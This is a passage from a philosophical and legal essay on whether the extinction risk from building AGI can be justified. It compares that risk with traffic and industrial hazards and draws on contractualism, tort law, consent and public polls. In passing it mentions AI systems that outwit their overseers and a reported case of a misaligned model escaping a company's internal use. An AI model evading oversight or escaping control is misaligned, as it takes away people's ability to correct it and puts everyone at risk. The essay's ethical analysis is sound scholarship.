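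Kent considers the objection that such limits would stop all progress. Some argue that a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones people already live with, such as the yearly chance of about 1 in 100 million that an asteroid ten kilometres across will hit the Earth. This test is much more lenient than Kent's, but an extinction risk of 0.15 percent per decade is still 15,000 times too high to pass it.

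### Equality and catastrophe

Catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) showed that anyone who prefers to balance risks equally between people must, other things being equal, also be "risk prone" about the number of deaths. For example, suppose that one person is certain to die and another is safe, so exactly one dies. A fairer arrangement gives each an independent 50 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25 percent chance that both die. In general, if two independent risks p and q have a fixed sum, the chance p × q that both people die is greatest when p and q are equal.

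People disagree about which consideration matters more. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk to every member. In a group of 100, the independent risks create a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths. Of the 118 people asked, 100 approved of sacrificing one person. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

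Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, and Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich say in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes. It also limits what either side can take from the proof here, because people's chances of dying are equal whether each person faces an independent 0.15 percent risk or everyone shares the same one. A person can therefore object to the shared risk without giving up any equality in people's chances.

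Concern for equality gives no reason to object to a risk of extinction. Road risks are very unequal, while everyone would face the same risk of extinction and share the same outcome. Someone who cared only about equality would therefore prefer the extinction risk to traffic. The case against the extinction risk has to rest on what people lose when nobody survives.

### Learning from accidents

Survivors of an ordinary disaster can investigate it, compensate the victims' families and change the rules. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. The historic risk from such activities was low, but by April 1996 Britain had a licensing scheme for companies that provided them. HSE's idea of a tolerable risk includes this kind of learning, since people tolerate a risk expecting that somebody will review it periodically in light of new knowledge.

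People can also use accidents to correct their estimates of risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, two of which killed their crews, so the engineers were roughly right. If the first failure had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been alive to correct the managers' estimate.

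Assuming that AGI is exactly as dangerous as driving hides a difference in how easily people can discover that they have underestimated the risk. If the estimate for road deaths is ten times too low, the next year's statistics will show the error and governments can respond. But people may learn nothing from the years they survive if their estimate for extinction is ten times too low. Price says that people facing novel risks don't have "the luxury of learning by trial and error", and concludes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it.

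A defender of AGI can reply that weaker AI systems will fail in smaller ways first, as cars and boilers did, and that developers can learn from those failures. This is a good reply if the smaller failures have the same causes as the one that would kill everybody. It is weaker if the worst failures appear only once a system can outwit the people overseeing it, because the first accident to reveal the problem might then kill everybody.

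### The Trinity test

The closest precedent is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues judged this very unlikely, but their report noted a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread through the air in a more complicated way than they had analysed. Häggström treats the decision to go ahead despite this caveat as the one striking predecessor of the gamble on AI. However, the report is dated 1946, so the physicists may have written the caveat after the test.

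Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, later seemed to say that they had accepted a definite risk. In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk meant some 7,000 expected deaths. A 0.15 percent risk is 500 times larger.

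Kent could find no basis for Compton's figure, because the Konopinski report contains no estimate of the probability. In 2000, through an intermediary, he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe considered the analysis definitive and saw no plausible way for the conditions for ignition to arise.

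If Bethe was right, Trinity is a poor precedent for knowingly accepting a small chance of extinction. The physicists went ahead because well-established physics gave them good reason to think the atmosphere would not ignite, and AI developers have no comparable theory of the systems they build. Compton's account still helps critics somewhat, because even a man who believed the risk was real and was trying to win a world war reportedly set his limit at three in a million.

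### Does ex ante contractualism see a difference?

If a person's chance of death is 0.15 percent whether people would die separately or all at once, an ex ante contractualist seems bound to count her objection as equally strong in both cases. Rheinberger and Treich similarly find that any measure of social welfare that considers only each person's expected welfare is neutral about catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* applies the same idea to charity, where the strength of someone's claim to help depends largely on how much she can expect to gain. On this view, each person has only a weak claim to a slight reduction in everyone's risk of extinction, even though billions of people share that claim.

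One reply is that a person's prospects include what happens to the people she loves. Suppose a mother and her two children each face an independent 0.15 percent risk of dying on the roads over ten years. The chance that all three die is about 3 in a billion, compared with 0.15 percent if the risk is extinction. If she mainly wants somebody in her family to survive, she has a much stronger objection to the extinction risk. But she also has about a 0.3 percent chance of losing a child on the roads, twice the chance of losing both in an extinction, which she would not survive to grieve. If she fears bereavement most, the extinction risk is therefore the less bad of the two for her. The reply strengthens the objection to extinction only for people who care enough about what outlives them.

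Judging the policy ex post, by the harms that people actually suffer, does not settle the matter either. An ex post contractualist may count the road victims' complaints in full because their deaths are almost certain, whereas the extinction risk will probably harm nobody. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) argues, against the most popular ex ante and ex post views, that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than save a few people from certainly suffering the same harm. This would stop a contractualist from dismissing a 0.15 percent risk of extinction merely because a few people are certain to die of something else. But the argument concerns small numbers of certain deaths, and there are 12 million road deaths, so it does not show that the extinction risk is worse than traffic.

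The point about learning is a better reply because it does not depend on adding up different people's complaints. Each person has her own reason to prefer a danger that others can measure and reduce. A contractualist who assumes that both risks stay fixed at 0.15 percent leaves out this reason.

### If only people now alive count

Decker argues that extinction is nothing special because everyone will die anyway, so it is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He adds that death does not matter at all to the dead.

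He is right that extinction would not increase the number of deaths among people now alive, unless somebody finds a way to prevent death. But the same is true of every fatal crash and every murder. A driver who kills a 30-year-old brings her death forward, and she loses the rest of her life. If people alive today have on average 40 years left, they would lose about 330 billion years of life in total if extinction came tomorrow. A reader made much the same objection in a comment on Decker's essay, writing that if only the living count, "shuffling current deaths is a really big deal".

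The indifference of the dead doesn't help Decker's argument either. His main reason for building AGI is that it might make people immortal, and immortality would be worth nothing if death were no loss. He can avoid this problem by judging the risk by what living people want, as he proposes elsewhere. But most living people want to avoid an early death, and extinction would defeat that wish for all of them.

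Decker has a stronger case on future people. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. A 0.15 percent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 15 trillion lives, over a million times the expected deaths among people now alive. Decker replies that no particular person would lose a life, because even a slight delay in conception produces a different person, so the people who would exist without AGI would not exist in a world that differed in the smallest detail. Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, also leaves future people out. She argues that a contractualist may object to the suffering, death and psychological trauma that extinction would cause existing people, but not to the loss of future lives or of civilisation. Kent gives future lives full weight, partly because he thinks human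 lives have value largely as part of an ongoing history, though he concedes that it is hard to say who would be harmed if that history ended.

Someone who counts only people now alive must therefore leave out the 15 trillion lives. They can still count the hopes living people have for their grandchildren, or for a language, faith or science they have devoted their lives to. A road death rarely ends such hopes, because other people carry them on, but extinction would end them all at once. Not everyone has such hopes, and nobody knows how much weight people would give them against living longer themselves. The objection about learning doesn't depend on these hopes. If the true risk is 10 percent rather than 0.15 percent, it endangers people who are already alive, and they may have no earlier accident to learn from.

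## Do people impose AGI risk on each other, or do a few impose it on everyone?

If an airliner crashes into a house, the pilot and the family inside may all die, but only the pilot creates the risk.

AGI raises the same issue, because extinction would kill the people who built the system along with everyone else. Under Fletcher's test of reciprocity, that doesn't make the risk mutual in the way the risk among drivers is, because the test compares only the risks people impose on one another, not those they impose on themselves. A pilot faces more danger from his own flying than any householder does, since he is aboard every plane he flies, but the risk he imposes on the householder is still nonreciprocal.

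### Who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes a method that first identifies who is exposed to a risk, who benefits, and who makes the decisions. One person can have several of these roles. The analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles, and finally considers how risks and benefits compare for each individual, how they are distributed, and what rights and power people have. Hansson intends the method to supplement ordinary risk analysis, which estimates the probability and severity of harm but leaves out justice and relationships between people.

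Sorting five people in this way gives the following result.

| Person | Exposed | Beneficiary | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes, to other drivers and to her own mistakes | Yes | Yes, over when and how she drives |
| Neighbour of a factory or power plant | Yes, more than most people | Partly, as a customer | Hardly: she can object, but the owner and regulator decide |
| AI developer | Yes | Yes, through pay, shares and whatever AGI achieves | Yes, though a junior engineer can only argue or resign |
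| User of AI | Yes | Yes, from today's products | Hardly: he chooses what to use, but not what companies train |
| Person who uses no AI | Yes | Perhaps, indirectly or later | No, except as a voter in some countries |

Everyone in the table is exposed, but a driver and somebody who has never used AI differ in the last column. A driver's decisions endanger other drivers, whose similar decisions endanger her. A person who uses no AI makes no decision that endangers the developers, so her position is much closer to that of the plant's neighbour than to the driver's.

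### Developers and their families would die too

An AI developer couldn't escape human extinction, so she has a personal reason for caution that many industrialists have lacked. A factory owner can live a hundred miles upwind of his chimney. Because developers share the risk of extinction, there is a good answer to anyone who suspects them of sacrificing other people to keep themselves safe.

But her exposure protects others only if her judgement is sound. If she believes the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent when it is really 10 percent, she will be as careless with their lives as with her own. Even if she is right about the risk, she may want to take it. A developer who shares Aaronson's Faust parameter would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction, and by going ahead she would impose it on a neighbour who would accept none. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 post on the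 forum LessWrong, compares this to gambling. A man may stake his own life on a bet that could make him rich, but others have grounds to object if he stakes theirs too.

The argument also covers very few people. Suppose 20,000 people work on the most capable AI systems and each has four close relatives. That makes 100,000 people, or about one in 82,000 of the world's population, and everyone else bears a risk that strangers chose to take.

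### Users help to pay for AGI

Over a billion people use AI products, and the money these products bring in helps fund more capable systems. A defender can say that these users impose AGI risk on each other, much as people who buy power from coal plants expose each other to pollution.

This argument is numerically stronger than one might expect. A 0.15 percent chance of extinction amounts to 12 million expected deaths, or 0.012 for each of a billion users. The world's vehicles, which also number more than a billion, kill about as many people in a decade, so an average vehicle accounts for roughly as many deaths as an average user. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, however, each user accounts for 0.8 expected deaths, nearly 70 times as many as a vehicle, and the argument would be a reason to stop using AI.

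This calculation assigns all the risk to users and none to developers, which is hard to defend. A driver who leaves her car at home removes the danger she would have created that day, but when a user cancels his subscription, the company loses a monthly fee and keeps training models. Electricity is also an imperfect comparison, because burning coal produces the power that customers buy. A chatbot's customers buy the use of an existing model, while the feared catastrophe would probably come from a later one that they haven't asked for and may not want.

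The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complains that frontier companies use contracts with their business customers to disclaim responsibility and push it onto smaller firms. The argument from users would similarly shift moral responsibility for extinction from the companies to the people who use their products.

Even if paying for AI made users full participants in the risk, the risk would be mutual only among users. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, describes the risks of training and deploying advanced AI as externalities, meaning harms to third parties who have no part in the transaction. If there were 1.5 billion users, 6.7 billion people would be third parties, including many who have never owned a computer.

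### Rival developers endanger each other

Rival AI companies, and the states behind them, do impose risks on one another. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* includes a scenario in which managers worry that China will use a stolen copy of their code. They order crude patches for the visible problems in their system so they can keep making it more powerful. When one person estimates the risk, another replies that they must take 5 percent more to keep up. If the other side reasons the same way, each side's haste increases the danger to the other.

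Rivals could also endanger each other after learning to make AGI follow orders. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a scenario in which several parties each have an obedient AGI and the first to attack would probably win. It calls this a non-iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by turning on the others, whatever the others do, but if all of them do so, they end up worse off than if they had all held back. "Non-iterated" means that they play only once, so no player has to fear retaliation in a later round.

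Among the rivals, these risks come close to passing Fletcher's test, which he also applied within narrow groups such as negligent drivers. But a negligent driver who hits a pedestrian can't defend himself by citing another driver's negligence. People in Kenya or Peru, whose governments are not racing to build AGI, are in the pedestrian's position. Even if every American and Chinese citizen counts as a participant through their government, which is a generous assumption, nearly four-fifths of humanity is left out.

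Rivalry might work better as an excuse. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.*, one of Fletcher's cases, a cab driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, even though a crowd of pedestrians was nearby. The court excused him because he was under threat. A developer could similarly plead that if she stopped, a more reckless rival would build AGI first.

Fletcher distinguishes between excusing an act and justifying it. If an act is justified, other people may do the same in similar circumstances, but if it is only excused, the rule against it still stands, and so in principle does the victim's right to compensation. So even if AI companies successfully pleaded compulsion, that would not show that racing to build AGI is permissible. Their plea is also weaker than the cab driver's, because he had only moments to react and had not chosen to meet a gunman, while they chose to enter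 the race and have had years to consider leaving it.

### Abnormally dangerous activities and common usage

American law has a category for activities that remain dangerous to others no matter how carefully people do them. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can always throw debris somewhere unexpected. If the debris injures someone, the blaster has to pay even if he took every reasonable precaution. This rule, called strict liability, is an exception to the usual requirement that victims prove negligence.

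The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls these activities "abnormally dangerous". Course notes from Lewis & Clark Law School reproduce its two conditions:

1. The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.
2. The activity is not one of common usage.

Blasting meets both conditions. Driving fails the second, so a driver who hits a pedestrian without being negligent generally owes her nothing.

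Fletcher thought reciprocity could explain the second condition. Few people take part in an uncommon activity, so those it endangers are unlikely to be creating the same danger in return. But this explanation doesn't fit every case, because an activity may count as common even if only one company carries it out, provided that it is "pervasive within the community" (Shavell 2018, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*). A gas company's pipes run all over town, so a court could treat its business as common, although the residents impose no similar danger on the company. Courts have also classed operating a dam, spraying pesticides and setting off fireworks as common.

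Shavell, a Harvard law professor, wants to abolish the exception for common activities. Strict liability might persuade a blasting firm to train its workers better, and that effect does not depend on how many other firms use explosives. A dangerous activity also causes more accidents when it is common, so the exception rules out strict liability where it could prevent the most harm. Motor vehicles killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in the United States in 2015. In France and Germany, drivers are usually strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists who were not at fault, and Shavell finds no other country with the American exception. He thinks the advisers to the first *Restatement* invented it in 1938.

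If Shavell is right, the exception is poor evidence that driving is fair to pedestrians. He does not propose strict liability for collisions between vehicles, where both sides often suffer damage and where Fletcher found the risk to be mutual.

### Does widespread use make AI training a common activity?

An AI company might argue that its work is in common usage because so many people use its products, but the strength of that argument depends on which activity a court considers. Using a chatbot is plainly common. Supplying models to the public might count as pervasive, like supplying gas, once those models run in most phones, offices and hospitals. The argument is much weaker for training frontier models, which only a few companies do. Weil rejects it for both training and deployment, which he calls "clearly not activities of common usage, at least with current technology", because both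 need enormous computing power.

A gas company also has a better claim to the exception than an AI developer, because its pipes bring the danger and the service to town together. A developer can endanger the public before it offers them anything. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan describes how companies use their most powerful models internally, mainly to improve and automate AI research. He reports that the first known case of a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) escaping from internal use and causing trouble outside the company recently came to light. The community at large neither does nor receives this internal work, even if many people use the company's chatbot.

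Weil considers the key issue to be the first condition, whether frontier AI creates a highly significant risk even when developers take reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute says it does, and compares frontier development to storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that judges could reach the same conclusion if the evidence persuaded them, or that state legislatures could require strict liability for certain AI harms. Ramakrishnan is more critical of such proposals, though he acknowledges that most scholars who have written on AI liability seem to favour strict liability or a hybrid of strict liability and negligence.

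Weil limits the claim to current technology. If training a frontier model became so cheap that millions of people did it at home, the activity would be common and the risk would be closer to mutual. But the risk would probably also be greater, since any one of those people could make the fatal mistake.

### Is deploying AGI an act of aggression?

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* makes a stronger charge than that the risk is one-sided. Its argument has three steps.

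1. Building AGI probably carries a non-trivial existential risk, which is enough for most people to consider it aggression.
2. Even an AGI that faithfully followed its creator's values would change the world in ways that many people do not want.
3. People and states that feel threatened may therefore take extreme measures to stop it, possibly including war.

To support the second step, the post imagines an inventor who must explain his plans to all eight billion people, one at a time, before he may deploy his AGI. Each person has a gun and may shoot him without punishment. The post predicts that he would be dead before he reached the hundredth person. It also argues that good results would not excuse him, just as a stranger who drugged a short-sighted man and surgically corrected his eyesight would still have wronged him.

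The thought experiment proves less than it seems to, because one violent objector is enough to stop the inventor, and one might have stopped the inventor of the car too. A commenter on the post similarly objected that the basic argument applies to industrialisation and any other world-changing technology. The commenter added that competing through invention, unlike typical aggression, is often good for the world, and that treating it as aggression would provide a pretext for almost any pre-emptive war. One company's values would not necessarily prevail either, since a competitor could sell AGI that does whatever its customers want. Another commenter said that nobody can blame the Wright brothers for every bomb dropped from a plane, and that giving up AGI would mean letting people go on dying of diseases it might cure.

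The first commenter conceded part of the charge. A state might have good reason to keep AI out of its army, for example because automated forces could stage a coup. If a rival automated its own army, the cautious state could be defenceless against a later attack. The risk would then be one-sided because the cautious state had refused to impose it.

These objections apply mainly to the second step. The commenter who predicted competing AGI services had set aside the problem of keeping AGI under control, and being able to choose among obedient systems doesn't help if a developer loses control of another one. The first step therefore still stands as a complaint about nonreciprocal risk, but "aggression" is a misleading name for that risk. Fletcher describes an assault as a rapid increase in risk directed at a specific victim. AGI developers are not aiming at anyone, so their conduct is more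 like building the reservoir in *Rylands* than like assault.

The difference affects what people at risk may do about it. The victim of an assault may fight back, whereas the mine owner in *Rylands* could only claim damages after his mine flooded. Damages can't remedy extinction, so people who object to the risk but reject violence need some way to refuse it beforehand.

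## Can anyone avoid the risk by moving away or refusing?

The simplest way to refuse a risk is to leave. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and trying to change things by complaining, campaigning or voting.

### What exit does for the people at risk

If people could easily leave but choose to stay, that is some evidence that they accept the risk. Suppose a tenant who lives beside a chemical works could rent an equally good flat five miles away for the same price. If she knows about the danger and still renews her lease, the owner of the works can plausibly say that she doesn't much mind it. The option to leave also lets cautious people move away while people who care more about low rent move in. It gives the owner a reason to make the works safer too, since workers or customers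 who dislike the danger can go elsewhere.

All of this depends on how hard it is to leave. In 1748 David Hume attacked the theory that people consent to their government by remaining in the country. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the theory to claiming that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying aboard a ship, though he was carried on board asleep and would drown if he jumped off. When only the well-off can move, people also stop sorting themselves by how much risk they will accept. Those who remain are there because they are poor, as many of the people nearest the Bhopal plant were. A neighbour who sells her house at a loss may put no pressure on the factory, because she bears the loss herself.

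Judges have faced a version of this problem when someone "comes to the nuisance", for example by buying a house next to a pig farm and then suing over the smell. The farmer can reply that the buyer knew about the pigs and probably paid less because of them. American courts usually weigh this reply without treating it as a complete defence. In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972), a developer had extended a retirement town towards an existing cattle feedlot. The Supreme Court of Arizona ordered the feedlot to move or shut down to protect the residents, but made the developer pay the reasonable cost because it had brought them there. The people at risk from AGI were there before the hazard, so an AGI developer cannot reply that they chose to live near it.

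Regulators can also keep hazards away from people. Since 1962, American siting rules have required an exclusion area around each reactor, where the operator controls who may enter. A "low population zone" surrounds that area, with few enough residents for the authorities to protect or evacuate them. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the zone's outer edge. When the utility Consolidated Edison proposed a large reactor in Queens, New York, many people objected to the location, and the company withdrew its application in 1964. Such rules protect city-dwellers partly by shifting the risk to people in the countryside, some of whom can't easily move. Still, they leave far fewer people exposed, and most people don't have to move to avoid the danger.

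### No distance from extinction

A company could build AGI in a remote desert data centre, but the distance would not protect anyone from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Refusing to use AI would not help either. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who reject nearly all contact with outsiders, do not use AI and have probably never heard of it, yet they would also die. Isolation and preparation might help only in lesser disasters. A billionaire's bunker might save him from a pandemic or a collapse of public order, and a remote farmer might survive a long failure of the power grid better than a Londoner.

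Refusing to use AI does not help either, because a developer that loses one subscriber keeps training models. If millions of users left together, the lost revenue might slow the developer down. But each of them would give up a useful product for a tiny reduction in risk, and people who kept their subscriptions would benefit just as much.

People can at least partly avoid some other harms from AI. A patient who distrusts a medical chatbot can ask a doctor instead, which protects her from the chatbot's mistakes, and the company loses a customer. She is only partly protected if the doctor consults the same chatbot. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car never chose to use it. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job: "I really don't have anything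 I can do to control it." He can't remove that threat by refusing to use AI himself.

Bold and cautious people can choose to live at different distances from a factory, but they can't each choose their own level of risk from AGI. Defenders of AGI can reply that nobody can opt out of a ban either. A woman with an incurable disease might gladly accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, and a ban would impose other people's caution on her. Everyone must live with the same decision, so neither side can settle the matter by appealing to individual choice.

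### A veto for everyone

A doctor must normally get a patient's informed consent before operating. The patient can refuse, and her refusal mainly affects herself. Häggström notes that the taxi driver in his story at least asked the passengers before trying to jump the canal, whereas Sam Altman has asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

But Häggström doesn't think the medical rule can simply be extended to large projects, and he cites a difficulty that Hansson raised in 2006. If everyone affected has a veto, most large projects will never happen. If people do not have a veto, it is wrong to say that they gave informed consent, because they had no right to opt out. Even nearly universal goodwill would not solve the problem. Suppose a project affects a town of 10,000 people and each resident independently has a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing to it. The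 chance that nobody refuses is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. A resident who had no real objection could also threaten to refuse in order to demand money. And a veto protects only those who would be harmed by going ahead, since nobody can veto the harm of leaving things as they are.

Defenders of AGI can therefore say that requiring everyone's consent would have ruled out railways and power grids as well. Häggström accepts this, but he argues that the companies still need collective consent from the population, given through a legitimate democratic process. He thinks they would need it even if they could avoid a catastrophe, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

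Häggström considers geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, the closest comparison in the literature because it too could affect virtually everyone on the planet. One proposal is to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A single country might be able to do this, and it could change rainfall in places whose inhabitants had no part in the decision. In 2021, researchers at Harvard planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for studying the idea, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight. The case shows that researchers can be expected to consult people outside their own country before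 they begin, which is more than AI developers have done. A defender of AGI might still see it as excessive caution, since the balloon endangered hardly anyone.

### Voting instead of leaving

With some other technologies, a say in politics makes up for the fact that people cannot avoid the risk. Hardly anyone can avoid traffic, but voters choose the legislators who set speed limits and require drivers to carry insurance. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Just over 50 percent voted against it, the government respected the result, and the plant never operated. Austrians got to vote on a specific proposal before the reactor could endanger them, though this was not informed consent in Hansson's sense because no individual voter had a veto.

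No country has held a comparable vote on AGI. Congress has passed no federal law on AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The lack of a law is weak evidence of public consent, because legislators may have failed to act for many reasons. A defender could fairly reply that people in a free country may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and that carmakers did not wait for a referendum, but that argument is mainly about what is legal. Nobody would survive extinction to vote for better rules, so having a say can make up for being unable to leave only if people get it before the risk is taken. The many people who have no vote in the countries where developers work would need a say too.

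Häggström says that democratic consent would require elections centred on AI risk, with voters who were well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition held. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* discusses a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken in May and June 2026, that supports Häggström's view. About 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. AI became more prominent before the midterm elections that November, after researchers at leading companies had warned publicly that it could kill everyone. Even then, the Los Angeles Times reports, few Americans thought either major party was better at handling AI, so a vote for one of them showed little about what the voter thought of AGI.

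If people voted on whether to build AGI, the majority could not shift the risk onto a minority, as it can by putting a hazardous plant in somebody else's neighbourhood. Voters who approved AGI would face the same chance of extinction as those who opposed it. The losing side could still complain that the majority had endangered them against their will, which is a much more serious complaint than people have when they lose a vote on speed limits.

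### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and public figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

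The two conditions are separate, so a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would still be forbidden if the public did not want it. That matches Häggström's view that developers need consent even if they avoid catastrophe. But not every signatory emphasised both. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell describing the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves out what the public wants.

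The statement does not say which public has to agree, how large a majority is enough or who should measure it. In *Keep the Future Human*, written before the statement, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argued that humanity as a whole should make such an irreversible decision deliberately. Aguirre, who is also the institute's executive director, said at the launch that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK", but that the institute had. The institute had only commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults.

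### What people tell pollsters

That survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), described "superhuman AI" to respondents before asking whether and how anyone should develop it. Other polls followed in September 2026, after the public warnings from AI researchers. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports on a Public First poll for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how fast companies should develop AI. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports on a Data for Progress poll about a proposed law.

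| Source | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 30% never; about 34% only once shown to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Digi24 | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue for significant benefits? | 45–51% pause; 30–40% continue |
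| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults | What should companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down; 14% keep the current pace; 5% speed up |
| Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence? | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters | Should companies build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% oppose |

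These answers count against any claim that the public has tacitly accepted the current course of AI development. Only 19 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to keep their current pace or go faster. But people who oppose the current pace don't necessarily oppose AGI, and the results vary with the options offered. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 American adults, most people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. In the six-country poll, where the question directly contrasted a pause with the benefits of continuing, about half of respondents chose a pause.

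Some people may be willing to take the risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63 percent of Americans in the six-country survey saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 percent wanted a pause. At least 15 percent therefore saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. They may have thought the benefits were worth it, or been among the 22 percent who didn't know.

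The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that only 5 percent of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the results by saying that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But that 95 percent includes people who were undecided and people who were content to leave development to normal business. The survey also deserves a careful reading because the institute campaigns for restrictions on AI. Respondents read that critics warn of "extreme risks" and that many researchers think human-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or weeks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits, and rated reasons on both sides.

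It is unclear how well informed these answers are. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. Only 34 percent of Americans listed AI. Knowing more about AI may not make people more willing to accept the risk. Bryson Gillette tested its respondents on what AI can already do, and 79 percent of the highest scorers thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest scorers. But 52 percent of those who worked in AI supported unrestricted development.

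A poll can show that many people object, but a company can't treat it as permission to endanger them. None of these surveys asked what chance of death people would accept or what they would want in return, though a patient would expect to discuss both before deciding whether to have an operation.

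## Would the benefits reach the people who bear the risk?

A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation expects to be better off for it herself. Hansson's equitable system of risk-taking must likewise benefit each person it endangers. If G is what she can expect to gain from the system and R is what she can expect to lose through the risk, then the condition is

G > R for every exposed person,

with the added requirement that people share the gains equitably. A project that brings one person a gain worth 100 and costs nine others 1 each comes out 91 ahead in total, so it would pass an ordinary risk–benefit analysis, but nine of the ten people have a complaint under Hansson's principle.

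The benefits of roads and electricity mostly reach the people who bear the risk. People who never drive still rely on deliveries and ambulances, and nearly everyone who breathes a power plant's smoke also uses electricity. Some people are left out, such as a family that lives downwind of a coal plant but isn't connected to the grid, but a government can see this and connect them.

People receive the benefits of roads and electricity while bearing the risk, so they can check whether they are better off. The largest benefits expected from AGI would come only after developers had built it, when everyone would already have faced much of the danger. Today's chatbots don't count towards those benefits, because people could keep using them even if companies stopped training more capable models.

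### Making those who profit pay

When an activity leaves someone worse off, the law can pass the cost to the people who gained. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating (1997) defends rules that make a business pay for the accidents characteristic of its activity, even if it took reasonable care. In one of his cases, the Iowa City waterworks saved the cost of inspecting its mains by leaving them in the ground until they broke. When a main burst and damaged someone's property, the court made the waterworks pay. Its customers had benefited from the savings and could now share the loss through their bills.

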